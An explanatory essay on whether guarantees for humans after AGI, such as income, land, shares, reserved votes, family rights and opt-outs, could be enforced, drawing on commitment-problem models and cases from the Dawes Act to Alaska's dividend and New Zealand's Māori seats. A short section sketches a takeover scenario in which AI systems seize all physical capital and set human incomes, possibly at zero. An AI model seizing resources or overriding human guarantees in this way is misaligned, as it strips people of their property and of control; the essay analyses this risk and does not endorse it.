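# Guarantees for humans after AGI that go beyond income, and whether they could be enforced

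## Why a guaranteed income might not protect people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all paid human work at least as well as people can. If it also costs less than human workers, wages stop supporting most people and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. The best-known remedy is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in their survey of the options, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, that no country has yet adopted one permanently.

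Since the 1990s, and mostly since 2024, a scattered group of writers has argued that people would need more than money. They want a settlement that also reserves other things for humans, such as company shares, territory and a vote that still counts. Many of these proposals amount to a floor, which is a minimum that a society promises every person and that later bargains, votes or markets may raise but not lower. A universal basic income can also be a floor if nobody can cut it, but preventing cuts is the hard part, and it is just as hard for the other guarantees.

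### Living on the payment

Suppose a woman in a fully automated economy receives 5,000 dollars a month from the state. She is comfortable by today's standards, but she owns no house, land or shares, and nobody would pay for anything she can do.

Someone who lives on a guaranteed income stays comfortable only while the payer is willing to keep paying. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a UBI gives citizens very little control over the capital that produces the income, because they can only vote for the policymakers who tax and regulate the firms. A UBI is unconditional by definition, but a later legislature can attach conditions. *The UBI dystopia*, an essay about people who live on state support today, describes Australia's cashless debit card for welfare recipients as one example of the control that such dependence invites. Growiec and colleagues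 also warn that unless countries coordinate, the owners of capital have a reason to move it abroad, which would shrink the tax base.

She also depends on prices. Suppose her rent and electricity cost 1,500 dollars a month and rise by 10% a year, because data centres and factories bid for the same land and power, while her payment stays fixed. Within thirteen years those two bills exceed the whole payment, even if everything else has become nearly free. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid jobs for humans might survive AGI, but he makes an exception for a similar case. If energy can be turned into computing, he says, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable (reported in Mohseni 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*). There has been little sign of such a squeeze so far. According to work that Growiec and colleagues cite, natural resources earn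 less than 5% of income, and that share has historically been rather flat. But those figures come from economies in which human labour was still scarce. Tying the payment to output or to the capital stock would help, though Growiec and colleagues predict that capital owners would lobby against it.

Finally, she needs a government that still answers to her. Democracy and the welfare state developed when industry needed workers who could read and lived close together in cities, which also made it easier for them to organise and strike. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that if those conditions disappear, democracy may eventually disappear too. Other writers call the slow version of this gradual disempowerment.

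### A promise that falls due too late

All of this stems from what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem. A party that will be stronger later cannot make its promise believable now, because nothing will force it to comply once it is stronger. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

There are two parties, the owners of the machines and everyone else, and two periods. In the first period, the economy produces 100 and cannot run without workers, who take 60 in wages. If the workers help build the machines, the economy produces 1,000 in the second period and needs no workers. The owners promise the workers a guaranteed income of 400 in the second period if they keep working for 60 in the first. If the owners keep their word, the workers end with a total of 460 and the owners with 640.

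In the second period, a strike would not hurt the owners, because nobody works. The workers can still cause disorder, which would cost the owners, say, 10. Owners who care only about their own gain will not pay 400 to avoid losing 10, so the workers get 10. The workers foresee this in the first period, so the deal is worth 70 to them instead of 460. If they refuse to build the machines, they earn 60 in each period, or 120 in total. The owners cannot solve this by paying more in advance, because even the entire first-period output would bring the workers' total to only 110. So the workers refuse and end with 120, while the owners end with 80, though the deal would have made both sides several times richer if the owners had kept it.

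If anything, the example is optimistic in assuming that workers would refuse, because real workers do not act as one party. Each gains by taking the wage while others hold out, and if enough do so, the machines arrive anyway and the promise fails later.

The structure comes from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, modelled a state whose chance of winning a fight is about to rise from p₁ to p₂. The declining state does better to attack at once whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is its cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, it attacks if its coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war. It fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", even though it does not expect to be attacked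 and neither side misreads the other. Fearon also shows that the rising state could avoid war by handing over some of the sources of its new strength before it has them. Several of the proposals for life after AGI are attempts to do that.

Reputation might not be enough to keep a guaranteed income in place, even though a payer that cheats once may find that nobody trusts it again. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that medieval rulers mostly repaid their lenders because they wanted to borrow again, but that a series of major defaults came when a second and usually more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. Automated industry would be a second and more plentiful source of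 funds for a state that has relied on workers' taxes.

North and Weingast conclude that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the major parties still have an incentive to abide by the bargain after making it. Their successful example is England after the revolution of 1688, when the Crown could no longer change the terms of its agreements without Parliament. Parliament represented wealth holders, so the people who stood to lose from a default could block it. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. This is good evidence that institutions can hold a ruler to a promise, though the Crown still needed the lenders' money.

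The vote is the nearest precedent for a promise to the poor. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models an elite that occasionally faces revolution. When revolution threatens, the elite can tax itself and pay the poor, but the poor know the payments will stop once the threat passes. They can still trust the payments if threats are frequent enough, but when threats are rare, the elite can prevent a revolution only by giving the poor the vote, and with it the power to set the tax. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. The problem after AGI is the model's assumption that the elite cannot take the vote back, which Acemoglu and Robinson defend by arguing that excluding voters is difficult once parties have formed.

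In an extension of the model in *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) consider a state that acts for capital owners and can meet the threat of revolt with transfers or force. The transfers needed to prevent revolt grow as automation raises inequality, while the cost of force stays fixed relative to output. As capital accumulates, the state therefore tends to switch to force, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or force is very expensive. In a democracy, capital accumulation also makes the owners more willing to back a coup. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but it suggests that even if transfers are the cheaper way to keep order at first, they may not remain so. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) treats the welfare state itself as a commitment device, but one that holds only as long as people do the political work of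 maintaining it.

Technology might ease this problem as well as worsen it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of "treaty bots", AI systems that could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. But unless someone finds a way to prevent it, whoever controls such a system would hold the power that the agreement was supposed to limit.

### What the proposals would reserve

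The proposals would reserve six kinds of things for humans. Productive property means land, shares or machines that earn their holder an income without a legislature having to approve it each year. Self-governed territory is land where a human community makes its own rules, including rules about AI. Political voice is a vote or veto that remains effective when the state no longer needs its citizens' work and new kinds of voters may outnumber them.

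The list includes having children because equal shares shrink as the number of holders grows, so someone will eventually propose limits on who may have them. The pressure for limits would be far greater with digital minds, which run on computers and can therefore be duplicated. An opt-out right would let people live without AI, or without technological enhancement, and keep their other rights. The last item is a share of cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting here could ever reach. If the economy expands into space, a guarantee confined to Earth would cover a shrinking part of what there is to own.

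Each of these is also a promise that can fail in its own way. The same five questions show how, and together they define enforceability, which here means how likely a promise is to be kept when someone powerful would gain by breaking it. The woman with the monthly payment can serve as the test case.

1. Who could break it? For a UBI, a simple majority in the legislature could be enough, or any group that no longer needs a majority.
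2. Would the holders notice? Everyone notices a missed payment. Few notice an indexing formula that runs a point below growth.
3. Who could respond, and at what cost? Voters and courts could, while governments obey them. Strikers could not.
4. Can it lose its value without being broken? Yes, through rents and power prices, or through an economy that outgrows a fixed sum.
5. Can it be restored afterwards? Here cash does well. A government can restart a payment next month, whereas land that a community has lost, or a way of life that has died out, may never come back.

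### The case that income is enough

None of this proves that a UBI would fail. The best evidence that one could last is that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, namely the destitute, the disabled and above all the old. Trammell and Ho say that no law of nature rules out a society that does so indefinitely. In their account, each rich citizen keeps paying taxes because a legal system funded by the others' taxes would pursue anyone who cheated. Recipients who worry about the future could also save part of their income and buy shares or land.

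Growth helps this case too, because a richer economy can keep people comfortable with a smaller share of resources. Mohseni models bargaining between humans and AI, or the people who control AI if it stays a tool. In this model, if AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, humans need only 1/s of them to be as well off as before AI. If s is 10, they need a tenth.

Keeping humans at their old standard of living would still take some fraction of output, even if a small one. If the other side does not care about humans and needs nothing from them, then in the model a deal to keep them at that standard exists only if humans can threaten to destroy more than that fraction of what the other side could produce. Growth lowers the fraction, but it also shrinks any fixed amount of damage relative to total output. Which effect is larger depends on whether machines become productive faster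 for their controllers' purposes than for everyone else's.

The welfare-state argument therefore assumes either payers who care or recipients with some leverage. Today's recipients have both. Pensioners vote in large numbers and have working children, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. An owner of robots in a fully automated economy does not expect to live on the payment one day. Trammell and Ho accept that one can reasonably want a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium among the wealthy, which a shock or a renegotiation could upset. How much weight the precedent deserves depends on whether people support the old out of care and habit or because the old still have power at elections, and this has not been tested.

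### If AI systems take control

Growiec and colleagues describe two futures in which promises between humans are no longer the main issue. In one, AI systems run their own economy beside the human one and respect human property, and the human share of the total gradually vanishes. In the other, the two economies conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AI systems take all physical capital. The AI systems then decide human incomes, which could be zero, and "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". The rest of their survey assumes that humanity avoids this outcome.

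Every other guarantee for humans, such as a title deed, a reserved vote or an exemption from AI, also depends on human law. After a takeover, such a guarantee would matter only if the AI systems chose to honour it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that they might, since all parties can gain from shared laws under which humans live on what they own. Mohseni counts this among the hopes that fail as AI grows more capable, unless the AI cares about humans or humans keep some power over it.

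## Land and shares promised by law before AI, 1887 to 2020

Governments have often promised land, self-rule or capital to people who could not enforce the promises. A few of these promises have lasted a century. Others failed because a legislature overrode them or because the holders, short of money, sold what they had received.

### American treaty land

In 1887 Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in the United States, much of it under treaties in which they had given up land elsewhere. That year Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, which allowed the government to split reservations into private plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, and sell the remaining land as surplus. The government did this to 118 of 213 reservations, according to the encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act*. By 1934, when the policy ended, more than 86 million acres had passed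 to non-Native owners. This was over 60% of the land Native Americans had held in 1887, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. That left about 52 million acres, though FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives 48 million.

The government confiscated most of this land by law, declaring 60 million acres "excess land" and disposing of them, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The other 26 million or so acres were lost mainly through sales of the private plots. Owners could not sell while the government held their plots in trust, usually for 25 years. When the trust ended, many owners were poor and had plots too small or too dry to support a family, and some buyers used intimidation or fraud. A permanent ban on sales might therefore have saved up to three-tenths of the lost land, but not the 60 million acres the government took.

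The federal government collected rents and royalties for the owners of land that stayed in trust, but it kept such poor accounts that it could not say what it owed them. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued in 1996, and the government agreed in 2009 to settle for $3.4 billion.

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 seemed to give the Kiowa and Comanche strong protection, because no sale of their common land was valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures from the two tribes and the Apaches who shared their reservation, for a deal that would pay two million dollars for their surplus land, including about 2.15 million acres fit for farming or grazing. A government agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so 456 signatures were enough. But a payment roll from the following winter listed 639 men aged 21 or over,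 which left the deal 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre when it was about $1.

In 1899 a tribal council asked Congress to reject the agreement. Congress ratified it the next year in a clause added to a bill about a reservation in Idaho, and the bill's title did not mention the Kiowa. Congress had also amended the terms without asking the tribes, although one amendment gave them 480,000 acres of shared grazing land.

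Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with Indians and that judges could not examine the signatures, the alleged fraud or Congress's motives. If the tribes had been injured, they should ask Congress for relief. The Court based this power on the tribes' "relation of dependency" and quoted an earlier ruling that described them as dependent on the United States "largely for their daily food". The tribes' reliance on state support thus became part of the legal case for overruling them, which is a bad precedent for anyone who expects to live on a guaranteed income. According to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, later courts have put some limits on Congress's power over tribal property, but none has overturned the decision.

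A court upheld one treaty promise 188 years after the government made it. In 1832 the United States guaranteed the Creek Nation land and self-government in what is now Oklahoma, in exchange for all Creek land east of the Mississippi. From 1901 Congress split the new land into private plots too, and Oklahoma went on to prosecute Native Americans there as if the reservation no longer existed. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the reservation still existed, at least for federal criminal law. Only Congress can abolish a reservation, and the majority wrote that if Congress wants to break such a promise, "it must say so". Congress had never clearly done so for the Creek reservation.

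*Half Of Oklahoma Within Native American Reservation, Court Says* (Annenberg Classroom, 2020) explains that the ruling concerns jurisdiction. Oklahoma lost the power to try Native Americans for serious crimes across about three million acres, including most of Tulsa, but nobody got any land back. The Creek government had survived partly by luck. Congress had planned to end it in 1906 but held back, and some members seem to have hesitated because they feared railway companies would end up with the land. Attitudes changed in the 1920s, and in 1936 Congress authorised the Creeks to adopt a new constitution.

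Requiring an explicit repeal is weak protection, since Congress can still pass one. But it helped here, probably because legislators would often rather let a promise lapse than vote openly to break it. The protection also depends on who sits on the court. In 2022, after one justice from the *McGirt* majority died, a new five-to-four majority let Oklahoma prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on the same land.

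### Promises with an outside guarantor

The tribes' basic difficulty was that the same government made the promise, kept the power to cancel it and ran the courts that heard complaints. An obvious remedy is to have another state guarantee the promise.

The Åland Islands are a Swedish-speaking archipelago with about 30,000 inhabitants. In 1921 the Council of the League of Nations awarded them to Finland, although most islanders wanted to join Sweden. In return Finland guaranteed their language, their self-government and measures to keep land in local ownership, and the islanders could have complaints forwarded to the Council. The League dissolved in 1946, yet the autonomy became stronger. Finland can no longer change the autonomy law without the consent of the islands' own parliament. When Finland joined the European Union in 1995, it secured a protocol that preserved Åland's restrictions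 on buying land.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. In Åland, the people who benefit from the rule have a veto over changes, which has replaced the outside guarantor. The case is encouraging, but Finland has never had much to gain by breaking the promise, and trying would have angered Sweden.

In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, freedoms and economic system for fifty years after the 1997 handover. The treaty named no arbitrator and set no penalty. A committee of China's own legislature has the final say on the meaning of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution. In June 2020, a year after mass protests began, that committee imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and required officials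 to vet every candidate.

China maintains that these measures are consistent with the treaty. Britain calls them a breach, but in practice it could only offer a route to residence, which well over 100,000 people from Hong Kong have used. The measures amounted to unilateral repeal, though the treaty remains formally in force. Hong Kong's bargaining power had also shrunk, as its economy went from about 18% of the size of mainland China's in 1997 to under 3% by 2020. That fits the commitment problem, although the protests and a more assertive leadership in Beijing probably mattered at least as much. Hong Kong has kept its separate currency and low taxes, from which China still benefits.

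### Shares that could be sold and shares that could not

Company shares are easier to hand out than land. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen, including children, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, predicted that one voucher would eventually be worth two cars.

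Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people sold their vouchers immediately, sometimes for less than ten dollars. Others gave theirs to funds that later collapsed or disappeared. Employees could also buy a controlling stake in their own company on favourable terms, and by 1994 managers and workers together held about two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised firm. In practice the managers were in charge, and over the following years they and outside investors bought out many of the workers. A few bankers acquired some of the most valuable oil and metals companies in 1995 through a separate scheme that did not use vouchers, so it is only partly fair to blame the vouchers for Russia's oligarchs, as people often do.

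Small shareholders can have good reason to sell cheaply even without inflation. Suppose a company is worth 1,000,000 and each of its 1,000 workers owns one share, nominally worth 1,000. If the manager pays no dividends and no single worker can outvote him, the share brings its owner nothing, and an offer of 50 looks attractive. Someone who buys 501 shares at that price controls the company for about 25,000. The workers would do much better if they all refused, but each of them gains by selling if the others will sell anyway.

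Congress had tried to prevent this in Alaska twenty years earlier. Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, Alaska Natives gave up their ancestral land claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a review by the congressional audit office (GAO), describes how the land and money went to new companies. Each eligible person received up to 100 shares in a regional company and often as many again in a village company. The settlement came to roughly 550 acres and 12,000 dollars for each of the nearly 80,000 people eligible. Nobody could sell the shares for twenty years.

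As the end of the ban approached, many of the companies were doing badly. In a survey summarised in GAO's *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983), 63 reported a profit for the previous financial year and 44 a loss. An outside buyer might have bought a company and its land at a low price. So Congress used the *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) to extend the ban until a company's own shareholders vote to end it. Until then, holders cannot sell or pledge their shares, and creditors cannot seize them. An heir who is neither a Native nor a Native's descendant gets dividends but no vote. The shares are close to inalienable, meaning that a holder may use them but may not sell, pledge or give them away. The main exceptions are inheritance and gifts to younger relatives.

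The ban seems to have achieved its main purpose. Forty years after the settlement, GAO found that boards elected by shareholders still ran all twelve of the regional companies that had received land. But according to a White House file in the Reagan Library, the 1971 act had assured shareholders that they could sell at fair value from 1991, so Congress protected them by withdrawing something it had promised them. A ban on sale also doesn't protect shareholders from bad management or bad luck. A thirteenth regional company, for Natives living outside Alaska, received cash but no land. It has been insolvent since 2007, and its shareholders could not have sold their shares while they were still worth something.

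Another difficulty is that the 1971 act gave shares only to people alive on the day it passed, so those born later had to wait to inherit them. By 2012 shareholders in five of the thirteen companies had voted to issue new shares to younger Natives. The rules allow this, but it shrinks each existing holder's stake, which is called dilution, and can reduce the dividend on each share.

For judging whether shares should be saleable, the Dawes plots are a better comparison with Alaska than Russia is, because Russia also had very high inflation and weak courts. The US government gave both the plots and the Alaska shares to Native Americans, with a temporary ban on sale. When the ban on selling the plots lapsed, people who needed money sold them. Congress extended the ban in Alaska, and Natives kept control. The cases are few, but they suggest that poor people will often sell an asset early and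 cheaply if they can, and that a temporary ban mostly delays this. The same argument has since come up over shares of outer space.

Even an inalienable share is protected only as long as the law that protects it remains in force. In the 1988 law, Congress cited its "plenary authority" over Indian affairs, the same power it had used against the Kiowa.

### The Alaska dividend

Alaska also has the closest existing thing to a basic income paid from publicly owned capital. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may only invest the principal, and spending it would take another amendment. But the constitution doesn't protect the principal from inflation, so the legislature has to vote money every year to maintain its value, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's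 Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

The fund's income has much weaker protection. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from some of it, under a formula set in ordinary law. The formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, which is slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that among everyone eligible.

In 2016, when low oil prices had left Alaska with a large deficit, the legislature approved the usual transfer for dividends, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote but never held one. One sitting and two former legislators then sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's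 income to dividends automatically, so that the governor could not veto the transfer each year.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution forbids reserving revenue for a special purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the judges found nothing in its text, its drafting history or the public debate that extended the exception to income coming out. Even after more than thirty years of payments under the formula, the dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

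The state has not returned to the formula. The Juneau Independent reports that Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed full dividends in all eight of his budgets and that the legislature rejected every one. In 2024 the state House also voted down a constitutional guarantee, according to the Juneau Empire. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have paid about $3,800, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026 residents received $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, estimates that the formula would have paid about $3,900. He campaigns for full dividends and argues that the cuts take more from 80% of families than other ways of balancing the budget would.

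This should worry supporters of a guaranteed income, because Alaskans were well placed to resist the cut. Everyone could see it, the recipients make up most of the electorate, they had independent courts to turn to, and the economy still needed their work. But legislators used the money to balance the budget and pay for things like schools, which many voters presumably also want, rather than taking it for themselves. The state has paid some dividend every year, and the principal, which the constitution does protect, is still there.

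### Where the comparison with life after AGI fails

In some ways humans would start from a stronger position than the people in these cases. The tribes mostly bargained after losing a war or under threat of removal. Today's voters still control legislatures, courts and armies, so they could entrench a guarantee, or distribute shares in the machines, before they lose their bargaining power. The tribes were also a small minority with a separate legal status, and Congress could take their land without making anyone else's title less secure. A guarantee for all humans would cover the legislators and judges who have to uphold it, which gives them a personal reason to do so, though a weaker one if they own enough capital not to need the guarantee.

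Scarcity might also matter less after AGI. Settlers wanted the land that the tribes held, whereas in Mohseni's model a rich enough economy can keep humans comfortable with a small fraction of its resources. But being able to afford a promise doesn't guarantee that it will be kept. Alaska cut its dividend to less than a third of the formula amount even though the fund could have paid in full.

In other ways the historical cases are too optimistic. The Creeks recovered some of what they had lost because American opinion changed and because they could vote, sue and run a government in a country still run by humans. If AI systems took control, or if the owners of machines no longer depended on other people, a similar change of opinion might never come. Åland had Sweden to turn to, and people from Hong Kong could move to Britain, but a transition that affects every country at once may leave no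 unaffected state to act as guarantor or refuge.

The pressure to sell could also be stronger. Russian managers knew more about their companies than the workers whose shares they bought, and a buyer with advanced AI might have a much larger advantage over an ordinary shareholder. Good AI advice could help the shareholder too, if it is cheap and honest.

The land losses after 1887 took place over 47 years, which gave politicians time to change course while tribes still had tens of millions of acres. The Creek ruling came more than a century after Oklahoma became a state. If an automated economy grows much faster, holders could lose most of what a guarantee covers before a court hears the first case.

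## Reserved votes, family rights and exemptions before AI, 1867 to 2020

Many poor owners lost their land or shares by selling them. A reserved seat in parliament, the right to have children or an exemption from a law cannot be lost this way, because nobody can sell it. But a majority or a stronger state could still withdraw these guarantees.

### Seats for a minority

New Zealand's Parliament created four seats for Māori in 1867, partly to balance representation between the North and South Islands. The South Island had gained seats after its population surged, and northern settlers hoped the new Māori seats, mostly in the north, would offset them, according to Te Ara's *Parliament established*, an entry in the national encyclopedia. Parliament meant the Māori seats to last five years, but in 1876 it extended them unless and until a later law expressly repealed them, according to NZ Initiative's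 *Maori Seats in Parliament*. As with the Creek reservation, lawmakers who want to end the seats have to do so openly.

For a long time the Māori seats limited Māori representation as well as guaranteeing it. Most Māori could not stand in the general seats until 1967. The number of Māori seats stayed at four for 129 years while general seats rose from 72 to 95, and by the early 1990s Māori were about an eighth of the population. Since 1996 the number of Māori seats has depended on how many voters choose the separate Māori roll, and it has been seven since 2002.

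A simple majority of MPs could abolish the Māori seats, while abolishing the general seats would take 75% of MPs or a referendum. The NZ Herald reported that MPs voted down a bill to give both the same protection. Even the 75% rule depends partly on MPs' restraint, because Parliament never protected the rule from repeal, and a simple majority could remove it before abolishing the general seats.

Seven Māori seats out of about 120 in Parliament are too few to block a law that the larger parties are determined to pass. In 2003 a court ruled that Māori could claim customary ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed, and the next year Parliament passed a law that gave the disputed land to the state. Tariana Turia, who held one of the seven seats for the governing Labour Party, resigned in protest and helped found the Māori Party.

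By 2008 the new party held five of the seven reserved seats. The National Party had promised to abolish the seats once it had settled historical Māori claims, but it had won only 58 of the 122 seats in Parliament. It could reach a majority with either the Māori Party or the right-wing Act party, which also had five seats. According to Te Ara's *Early arguments for abolition*, National's government agreed with the Māori Party to withdraw a planned referendum question about the reserved seats. In 2011 Parliament replaced the foreshore law with one that allowed claims again. So reserved seats guarantee that a minority is heard, and when the larger parties are closely matched, they also give it something to bargain with.

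The Māori seats are in question again. After the November 2026 election, National, Act and New Zealand First hold exactly half of Parliament's 130 seats, and Opportunity, a small centrist party, holds the balance of power (Rātana, 2026, *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?*). Act's leader, David Seymour, may demand a binding referendum on abolishing the Māori seats, possibly in November 2027 (Oliver, 2026, *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*). Māori would be a minority of the voters in that referendum. Seymour argues that Māori win election without reserved seats, and the preliminary count did show 36 Māori MPs elected, about five times the number of reserved seats. But those MPs mostly answer to parties and voters who are not Māori.

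National has a selfish reason to hesitate over abolishing the Māori seats. The pollster David Farrar (2026), in *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, estimates that National would probably lose nine general seats if voters on the Māori roll moved to the general roll. The Māori seats may therefore survive partly because they keep Māori voters out of close contests in the general seats.

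India ended a similar guarantee in 2020. Since 1950 its constitution had provided two seats in the lower house for Anglo-Indians, people of mixed British and Indian descent, and parliament had renewed them every ten years. The government let the seats lapse, citing a census that had counted only 296 Anglo-Indians, a figure the community disputed. The constitutional amendment that let them lapse also renewed 131 seats for tribal peoples and for Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable. These groups are about a quarter of the population, and every large party needs their votes.

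### Rules that are hard to change

Germany's constitution has one of the strongest forms of entrenchment. An ordinary amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but Article 79(3) makes amendments that affect the federal structure or the principles in Articles 1 and 20 "inadmissible", whatever the majority (Constitute Project, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*). Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 defines Germany as a democratic and social federal state. The drafters remembered 1933, when the German parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws, after many opposition members had been arrested.

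In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court derived from those two articles a right to the minimum income needed for a dignified life. This may be the closest any country has come to a guaranteed income that no legislature can abolish. But the court left the amount to parliament, which raised the basic monthly payment for a single adult from 359 to 364 euros. A constitution can therefore protect the right to a minimum income while still letting legislators decide most of what people receive.

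The court has never struck down a constitutional amendment under Article 79(3). It upheld the 1993 amendment that sharply narrowed the right to asylum. The clause may have deterred worse amendments, though that would be hard to detect. No German government since 1949 has tried to abolish democracy, so the clause has not been tested against the threat its drafters had in mind. Even then, it would work only if the government obeyed the court.

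Constitutions usually don't last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, listed 792 constitutional systems that independent states had adopted since 1789. By 2006 governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Averaging only the constitutions that had ended would understate how long they last, so the researchers used survival analysis, which estimates the risk of ending at each age and counts a constitution still in force as having lasted at least until the study ended. Half were gone by age 18 and about a fifth reached 50, so a child born under a new constitution will probably outlive it. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median of 19 years.

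Constitutions that are easy to amend last longer. In the 2007 estimates, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. A leader who cannot change a rule legally may discard the whole constitution. Getúlio Vargas did this in Brazil in 1937, when the three-year-old constitution barred him from re-election.

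If a constitution is easy to amend, a majority can remove one guarantee and leave the rest in place. A constitution that is hard to amend protects that guarantee better in quiet times, but the whole document may be lost in a crisis. Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814, and The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes research that credits its flexibility. Amendment can also remove harmful clauses. Norway's constitution originally banned Jews from the country, and parliament removed the ban in 1851.

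The lifespans probably exaggerate how often individual rights disappear, since a new constitution often copies much of the old one. Across 92 features, Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between replacement constitutions and their predecessors, where 1 is a perfect match. The link with flexibility may also not be causal, because stable countries may be more willing to adopt easy amendment rules.

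### Having children

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, includes the right "to marry and to found a family". It does not specify a number of children and is not legally binding. Before and after 1948, governments restricted childbearing when they believed certain births harmed everyone else.

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Officials had called Buck, her mother and her baby feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that because a state can ask its best citizens to die in war, it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". School records suggest that neither Buck nor her daughter was intellectually disabled. Buck's foster parents had sent her away after a relative of theirs raped her. Her lawyer was an ally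 of the institution and barely contested the case. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's.

Fifteen years later the Court stopped Oklahoma from sterilising Jack Skinner, who had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Court called procreation a basic civil right, but it ruled on the narrower ground that Oklahoma treated similar offenders unequally, because it would sterilise repeat thieves and spare repeat embezzlers. The Court did not overrule *Buck*, and states continued to sterilise people into the 1970s.

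China restricted births on a far larger scale. In 1980 its leaders told most couples to have only one child, because they feared that population growth would cancel out economic growth. Local officials enforced the limit with fines, dismissals and forced abortions, and in 1983 alone doctors sterilised about 20 million people. Births per woman had already fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, so demographers dispute how much difference the policy made. The government, by then worried about having too few workers, ended the policy in 2016 and now pays parents a subsidy.

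China usually let ethnic minorities have more children than the majority. But from 2017, officials in Xinjiang enforced birth limits on Uyghurs much more harshly, and the region's birth rate fell by almost half in two years. The earlier leniency had depended on the government seeing no threat in the size of the Uyghur population.

These cases make the right to have children look fragile, even though almost everyone values it. Officials could always argue that one family's child would burden other people through heredity, crime or pressure on food and jobs. They could act without good evidence if enough people in power agreed. Lifting a limit on births also comes too late for people who can no longer have children.

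### Living outside the system

The Amish are mostly rural Christian communities that reject much modern technology. In the 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three fathers from Amish and related Mennonite families refused to send their children after the eighth grade, at about 14, and a court fined each father five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the convictions violated the fathers' freedom of religion.

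Under the exemption, a small number of children would miss only a year or two of schooling. The judges also stressed that the Amish had three centuries of history, obeyed the law and supported themselves. They doubted that many other groups could make such a case, and added that a merely philosophical rejection of modern society would not qualify. On that reasoning, someone who wanted to live without AI for non-religious reasons would have a weak claim.

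Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. A community's right to opt out can prevent its members from opting back in. For example, a child who leaves school at 14 will find it harder to become a doctor.

The Amish owe their exemption from Social Security, the US state pension system, more to public sympathy. They object to insurance on religious grounds and care for their own old people. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who had refused to pay, while he was using them for the spring ploughing. The newspapers took his side. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of sects that had existed since 1950 and supported their own dependants, as long as those members gave up all benefits. The exemption cost the government little, since it lost the taxes but did not have to pay the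 pensions.

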